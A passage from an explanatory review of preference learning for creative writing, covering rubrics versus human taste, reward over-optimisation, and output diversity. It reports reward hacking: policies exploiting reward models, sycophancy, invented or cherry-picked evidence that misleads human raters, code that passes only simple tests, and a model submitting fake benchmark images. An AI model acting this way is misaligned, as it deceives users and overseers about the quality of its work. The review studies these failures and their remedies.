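For example, if one proposal in ten was new and the round raised the AUC by 0.009, everything still undiscovered should add about 0.001 in total, assuming each later round adds a tenth as much as the one before. For the stories, the estimated ceiling was 0.668, barely above the 0.665 already reached.

The method assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first. The researchers checked this by stopping earlier searches at 30 different points, and the later gains stayed within the estimate every time. A search could still miss one very valuable criterion, but to close the gap for stories, that criterion would have to raise the AUC by about 0.12, twice the combined gain from the last 136 criteria.

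### How far does the result go?

The gap may partly reflect popularity. The data are votes, prizes and acceptances rather than direct choices between two texts. Votes depend partly on exposure, and citations measure attention as well as quality. The researchers tried to remove such influences, including length, topic and posting time. As they removed more, the trained model's AUC for stories fell from 0.79 towards 0.73. If the criteria's AUC stayed at 0.665, they would then miss about 28%. The paper's own range for this task is 34% to 43%, perhaps because the same corrections also lower the criteria's score.

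The trained model may also have learned the tastes of one community, r/WritingPrompts. The LitBench reward model, which was trained on votes from the same forum, mostly failed on comparisons from elsewhere. Some of what the criteria missed may therefore be specific to that forum's tastes.

All the trained predictors were versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and the full model was trained only once for each task. A larger model might learn more from the same decisions, which would widen the gap. However, no expert wrote a rubric for the study, and a good editor might narrow the gap by finding criteria that automatic searches overlook.

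Spangher and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the gap, such as badly worded criteria and poor ways of combining them, but part of it remained. They do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people use but cannot put into words. Two people who read texts with large gaps often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. Novelty depends on what else readers have seen. A judge that reads one story can't tell that the forum had fifty like it last month, but a model trained on the forum's stories might. The part of the gap due to novelty therefore comes from missing information and may have little to do with the limits of language.

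### Can taste be put into words?

In *Why We Like Things*, Nguyen (2026) describes a popular belief in the technology industry that taste can't be put into words and will remain a human skill after AI takes over production. Shopify's co-founder, for instance, lists taste among the "unquantifiable things". Nguyen points out that people who invoke taste often don't explain what it is, and that British politicians in the 1830s treated it as something schools and museums could teach. If people acquire taste by looking at many examples alongside others, a model that learns from many human choices may acquire some of it too, even if nobody can write it down.

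A stronger argument is that rules can never be enough. Spangher and colleagues cite a study in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. They also cite the sociologists Harry Collins and Martin Kusch, who argue that some activities resist fixed rules because a social group keeps changing what counts as doing them well. Their example is writing a genuine love letter. If people followed a rubric, everyone would soon recognise the letters it produced.

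The literary scholar Leif Weatherby disagrees that only humans have taste. He told Nguyen that language models already contain judgments of taste, from literary criticism to people's ratings of answers. On this view, stronger judges should be able to make better use of the same written criteria. The results for humour support this, since "likely to be shared" is a useful criterion only for a judge that has learned a lot about what people share. Spangher and colleagues agree that what can be put into words depends on the judge, but they estimate that even an ideal judge would raise the criteria's AUC by at most 0.031 on any task. The estimate extrapolates from existing models, so it could be wrong.

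I think the reply is right about AI judges but much less convincing about rubrics. A judge that picks the better story can use everything it has learned about fiction, including things it could not explain. On LitBench, the best AI judge without special training came within five points of the trained reward model. But such a judge can't be inspected the way a list of criteria can, and we can only find out whether it judges well by comparing its choices with people's.

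### Using people's choices to calibrate the judge

The simplest way to combine human choices with an AI judge is to use the choices to test the judge. About 400 comparisons are enough to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, how often the judge agrees with people. Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap between written criteria and human choices for each task, then relying on criteria where the gap is small and leaving more decisions to people where it is large. Developers should repeat the test during training because the policy's stories change.

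Human choices can also shape the judge. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* derives its criteria from them, and *EnGRICH* trains a judge on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which come with people's written critiques. Writing a critique takes longer than making a choice, so only a fifth of the comparisons include one.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much expert feedback a cheap judge needs. Their policy, Qwen3-8B, wrote 1,000-word stories, and another copy of the same model judged them. The expert was Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model standing in for a person. Training directly on the expert's scores raised the stories' average by 39 points out of 100, but took roughly 150,000 gradings. The researchers then trained on the cheap judge's scores instead, pausing from time to time to collect new critiques from the expert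 and update the judge:

| How the judge used the expert's feedback | Share of the 39-point gain | Expert gradings compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | A few, only to decide when to stop |
| As a rubric written from the critiques | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| As training data | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| As training data, with more gradings | 100% | 3 times fewer |

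Rewriting the rubric after the first update brought little improvement, whereas a judge trained on the full critiques kept improving the policy. Training the judge on the expert's scores without the critiques worked much less well. So the critiques were more useful as examples to learn from than as a list of rules. Even the version with 20 times fewer gradings would require a human expert to spend about 500 hours reading 7,500 stories, plus the time to write the critiques.

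## What goes wrong when the learned reward is pursued too hard?

A reward model predicts people's choices imperfectly, and training favours whatever the model scores highly, including bad outputs that it overrates. At first the policy mostly improves. Later it increasingly exploits the reward model's mistakes, so the policy's scores keep rising while people like its outputs less. Researchers call this over-optimisation. For example, FLUX.1-dev produced glaring colours after training on HPSv2.

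### How quality rises and then falls

Tracking over-optimisation with real people takes many comparisons at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the gold model's 100,000 comparisons. They then used a smaller model's scores to train a policy or pick the best of $n$ outputs, and measured the true quality of the results with the gold model.

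Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. The gain in true quality followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constant $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the reward model's mistakes pull it down. Each method has its own values. With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ selection gives roughly these results:

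| Outputs to choose from | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0 |

Quality peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at 2.7 times that distance. The smaller model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score won't see the decline.

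Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved true quality, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. Surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion weights over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion.

Random errors alone would probably not cause the fall in quality. Suppose a reward model's score is a poster's true quality plus random noise that varies just as much. On average, half of a high-scoring poster's lead is then luck, but posters with higher scores are still better. For quality to fall, the errors have to get worse among the highest scores, for instance because those scores go to strange outputs unlike anything in the comparisons.

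### How much training can the comparisons support?

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, but the overall pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgments. A simple parabola in $d$ fit about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

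Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the quality of outputs follows a bell curve, they prove that

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among outputs, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all outputs that would suit a given request. Whichever is smaller, $K$ or the logarithm, sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original policy can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

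The logarithm grows slowly. If $p = 1$, the limit is $3.9\sigma$ with 1,000 comparisons and $5.4\sigma$ with a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by only 38%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion weights and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, the best gain from best-of-$n$ selection followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit). A curve in $\sqrt{M}$ reached only 0.803, but one in $\log M$ reached 0.990, so this test can't distinguish the two logarithmic forms, although $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit the larger models better. The pattern was much the same when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

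The rule has not yet been tested with human choices or with a policy that is being trained. The theory also assumes the developer picks all the pairs before seeing any answers, so it doesn't set a limit for online training.

### Brakes, ensembles and fresh comparisons

The KL penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the original model, but it may do little else. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made true quality level off earlier without raising it at any given distance from the original model, much like stopping training sooner. They warn that this could depend on their settings. The penalty is still useful as a reliable way to limit how far the policy moves. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a model with 2.8 billion parameters trained stably with the penalty at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. When the researchers replaced the penalty with a reward for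 randomness, any learning rate above 10⁻⁷ caused rapid over-optimisation.

Another remedy is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. If three models score a poster 3.0, 0.7 and 0.5, the high score is probably one model's mistake, and taking the lowest removes it. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found such ensembles reduce over-optimisation and a 2023 study that found they do not eliminate it. An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members share, and models trained on the same comparisons will share many. Caution can also reduce accuracy somewhat. The reward model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which used the bottom of a range of scores, lost two percentage points on helpfulness.

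Collecting new comparisons during training helps correct the reward model's mistakes directly. If a policy learns that enormous yellow letters score well, people see the posters and reject them, and the reward model learns to score them lower. This doesn't have to reduce the final win rate, since online training did better than offline training in simulations by Asghari and colleagues. But they also needed the affirmative nudge to stop online training from getting worse after a while, so new comparisons alone don't make training safe. Collecting them also requires someone to be available to judge while training runs.

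### Length, polish and agreement

A reward model learns whatever predicts people's choices, whether or not they care about it. Before LitBench balanced its pairs, the longer story won 65% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.62 points in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a reward model learns to add 0.62 points whenever a story's length doubles. A story padded from 500 words to 8,000 then gains about 2.5 points, and the model predicts that it would beat the original in 92% of comparisons, even though nobody compared stories so different in length. Padding is also much easier to learn than writing a better ending.

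In OpenAI's summarization work, about a quarter of the larger model's lead over the human-written summaries came from writing longer summaries.

Polish and agreement can work the same way. If a user says that a poster needs more purple, an answer that praises the idea may be chosen more often than one that explains why purple text would be hard to read. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier evidence that people approve flawed answers when they are assertive, long or flattering. In one 2023 study it cites, a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote longer but worse answers. In another from that year, a model trained to be helpful became more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

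Balancing the data removes a shortcut before the reward model can learn it. In LitBench, balancing the training data for length helped more than the lost data hurt, at least on a test that was also balanced for length. The same method could keep a reward model from learning to favor answers that agree with the user, if developers collected enough pairs in which the better answer contradicts the user.

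Correcting for length during training is less effective. In the 2024 experiments with DPO-like methods, a length correction changed how much win rate the model gained for a given divergence, but it did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A model that can no longer gain by padding may exploit something else. Smaller models and models that could move only a little from their starting point relied more on length.

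### Answers that only look right

The reward model can also correctly predict people's choices when those choices are wrong. Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks where the right answer was known. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

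For the reading task, the rewards came from models trained on human judgments. One had learned from general chatbot comparisons and the other from judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was a pass on the two simplest tests, because people tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own. PPO training with these rewards had the following effects:

| Task and reward | Answers people approved | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers people accepted |
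|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. In the second row, people ended up wrong more than half the time. The trained models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

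*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found serious problems in the earlier paper's code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut the text off so early that 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. Because neither the policy nor its reward could depend on the truth, the policy had almost nothing to learn except how to sound persuasive. The code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

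They repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the text again, as in the original code, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full story therefore explains most of the improvement in accuracy, while the newer model or the reasoning may explain why accuracy stopped falling.

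Wen and colleagues told Chandna's team that they had limited the evaluators' information by design, since real evaluators often can't check everything either. That is true of some rating work, but Wen and colleagues didn't mention this reason in their paper, and a company would try to avoid training on questions its model cannot answer. The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF and better evidence about training in which nobody can check the work. Chandna's team tested one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation, so they have not shown that people would judge the new model's answers correctly.

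They don't dispute the general risk and note that training on users' feedback has misled people in real products. The obvious remedy is to give raters and reward models what they need to check the work, such as the full text, more time or the ability to run the program. In the repeated experiment, this did not reduce the reward, which still rose, but with the longer texts each run took about three days on eight specialised processors. Engineering work needs the same care. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model for the Remote Labor Index.

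### Why the outputs become alike

Training can also make a policy repeat itself even when the reward is right. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that without a KL penalty, even a perfect reward would favour a policy that produces only the best output. A model trained to tell jokes, for example, would tell the same one every time, which nobody wants.

A small penalty weight $\beta$ has nearly the same effect, as with the posters earlier. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a further problem with pass-or-fail rewards. The ideal policy would always pass and keep all its variety, but a real network may not be able to represent it. As $\beta$ shrinks, any advantage in pass rate eventually outweighs closeness to the original model, which pushes training towards a few safe outputs.

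Raters' liking for the familiar is a separate cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias, and model the learned reward as true quality plus a bonus for text that the original model finds probable:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

They leave room for a term that is the same for every output, which makes no difference to training. Putting this reward into the solution for the best policy gives

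$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If $\alpha = 0$, two equally good outputs keep the ratio of their original probabilities, however small $\beta$ is. If $\alpha$ is positive, the more familiar one gains. The table shows how many times as probable one output is as the other after training:

| Two outputs | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
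|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, one twice as probable before training, $\alpha = 0$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same two outputs, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 2.1 | 4 | 64 |
| Equally probable before training, one better by 0.1 points, $\alpha = 0$ | 1.1 | 2.7 | 148 |

The last row shows the effect of a small $\beta$ alone, and the middle row adds the raters' bias. A stronger KL penalty reduces both.

To look for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters had given higher helpfulness marks to answers that were more probable under an untuned language model. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

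These numbers can't go directly into the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, 0.57 becomes about 0.006. Even 0.006 might matter, because total log-probability can differ greatly between answers. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so part of the apparent preference for the familiar may be a sensible preference for clear writing. The study is therefore better evidence that the bias exists than of how much variety it destroys.

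### Do different models give the same answers?

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the most similar. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

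Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. But two answers to the same request score around 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests, which is still two to three times as many.

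Nobody knows yet whether people would be more original than models. Human writers have also long used rivers as a metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried collecting answers from people online, but suspected that language models had written most of them. We also can't tell from the similarity between models how much preference training contributes to it, because models may share training text and learn from one another's output.

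The same dataset contains 31,250 human judgments, from 25 people per example. Reward models matched people's ratings less well when those people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. Training a policy with a reward model that misses these differences in preference does little to preserve answers that only some people love.

### Asking for variety

Some of the lost variety comes back if the user changes the request. Verbalized Sampling asks a model for, say, five jokes along with their probabilities. An automatic measure of diversity, where higher is more varied, gave these averages across models:

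| Task | One answer at a time | Five at once | Five at once, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the improvement came from asking for several answers at once, but adding probabilities made more of a difference in people's ratings of stories. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the diversity of stories at 2.74 for single answers, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from the list. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that both kinds of list somewhat lowered quality as scored by an AI judge, though less in larger models.

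*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no general advantage in asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of those answers when asked to list up to 100, and 78% when given the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. Among answers that a language model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. They did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

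### Rewarding variety during training

A developer who wants the policy itself to stay varied can use a stronger KL penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that this preserves variety but lowers training accuracy somewhat, and helps only if the original model is reasonably good. For images, the penalty had almost no drawback in the Flow-GRPO experiment. But developers can't detect a loss of variety by measuring the randomness in an image model. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) explains that a fixed schedule sets the noise at each denoising step, so the measured randomness stays constant even as the finished pictures become alike.

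Variety can also be part of the reward. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, tested this on models that play characters in conversation. Their method, PPR-GDE, changes GRPO as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of replies to one request, and the computer pairs them at random.
2. An AI judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped. If the two verdicts disagree, the pair counts as a tie and neither reply affects the update.
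3. A losing reply gets $-\gamma$. A winning reply gets $\gamma$ times the length of the shortest winner divided by its own length, so a winner twice as long as the shortest one gets half the reward.
4. A separate network turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Within a small subgroup, the reply furthest from the average meaning gets a diversity reward of 1, the closest gets 0, and the others fall in between.
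5. The computer multiplies the diversity reward by a weight $\lambda$, adds it to the preference reward, and calculates advantages as in GRPO.

If four replies lie 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.20 from the average, their diversity rewards are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. When all the distances are nearly equal, every reply in the subgroup gets 0, so training doesn't magnify meaningless differences. A reply can be unusual because it is nonsense, but as long as $\lambda$ is smaller than $\gamma$, an unusual reply that loses its contest can't get a higher reward than a winner.

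These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model with 3 billion weights. The last column counts groups of replies with similar meanings:

| Training | Fits the character's style | General answer quality | Knows the character | Clusters of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 3.11 | 4.20 | 3.28 |
| PPO | 4.71 | 2.74 | 4.72 | 1.54 |
| GRPO | 4.88 | 2.51 | 4.79 | 1.98 |
| PPR-GDE without the diversity reward | 4.97 | 2.81 | 4.90 | 1.84 |
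| PPR-GDE | 4.99 | 2.60 | 4.93 | 2.27 |
| PPR-GDE with ordinary scores instead of contests | 4.22 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 7.67 |

The diversity reward raised the number of clusters from 1.84 to 2.27, recovering about 30% of the variety that training had removed. Style and knowledge of the character did not suffer, but general answer quality fell from 2.81 to 2.60. In the last row, where the preference signal was too weak to limit the diversity reward, the replies became more than twice as varied as the untrained model's, and much of the improvement in role-playing disappeared.

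PPR-GDE produced 15% more clusters than GRPO on this model, and 26% and 47% more on two smaller ones. Its general answer quality was higher than GRPO's on two of the three models but much lower on the smallest, at 2.25 against 2.99. All these scores came from automatic evaluation, so it is unclear whether people who talk to the characters would notice or prefer the extra variety.
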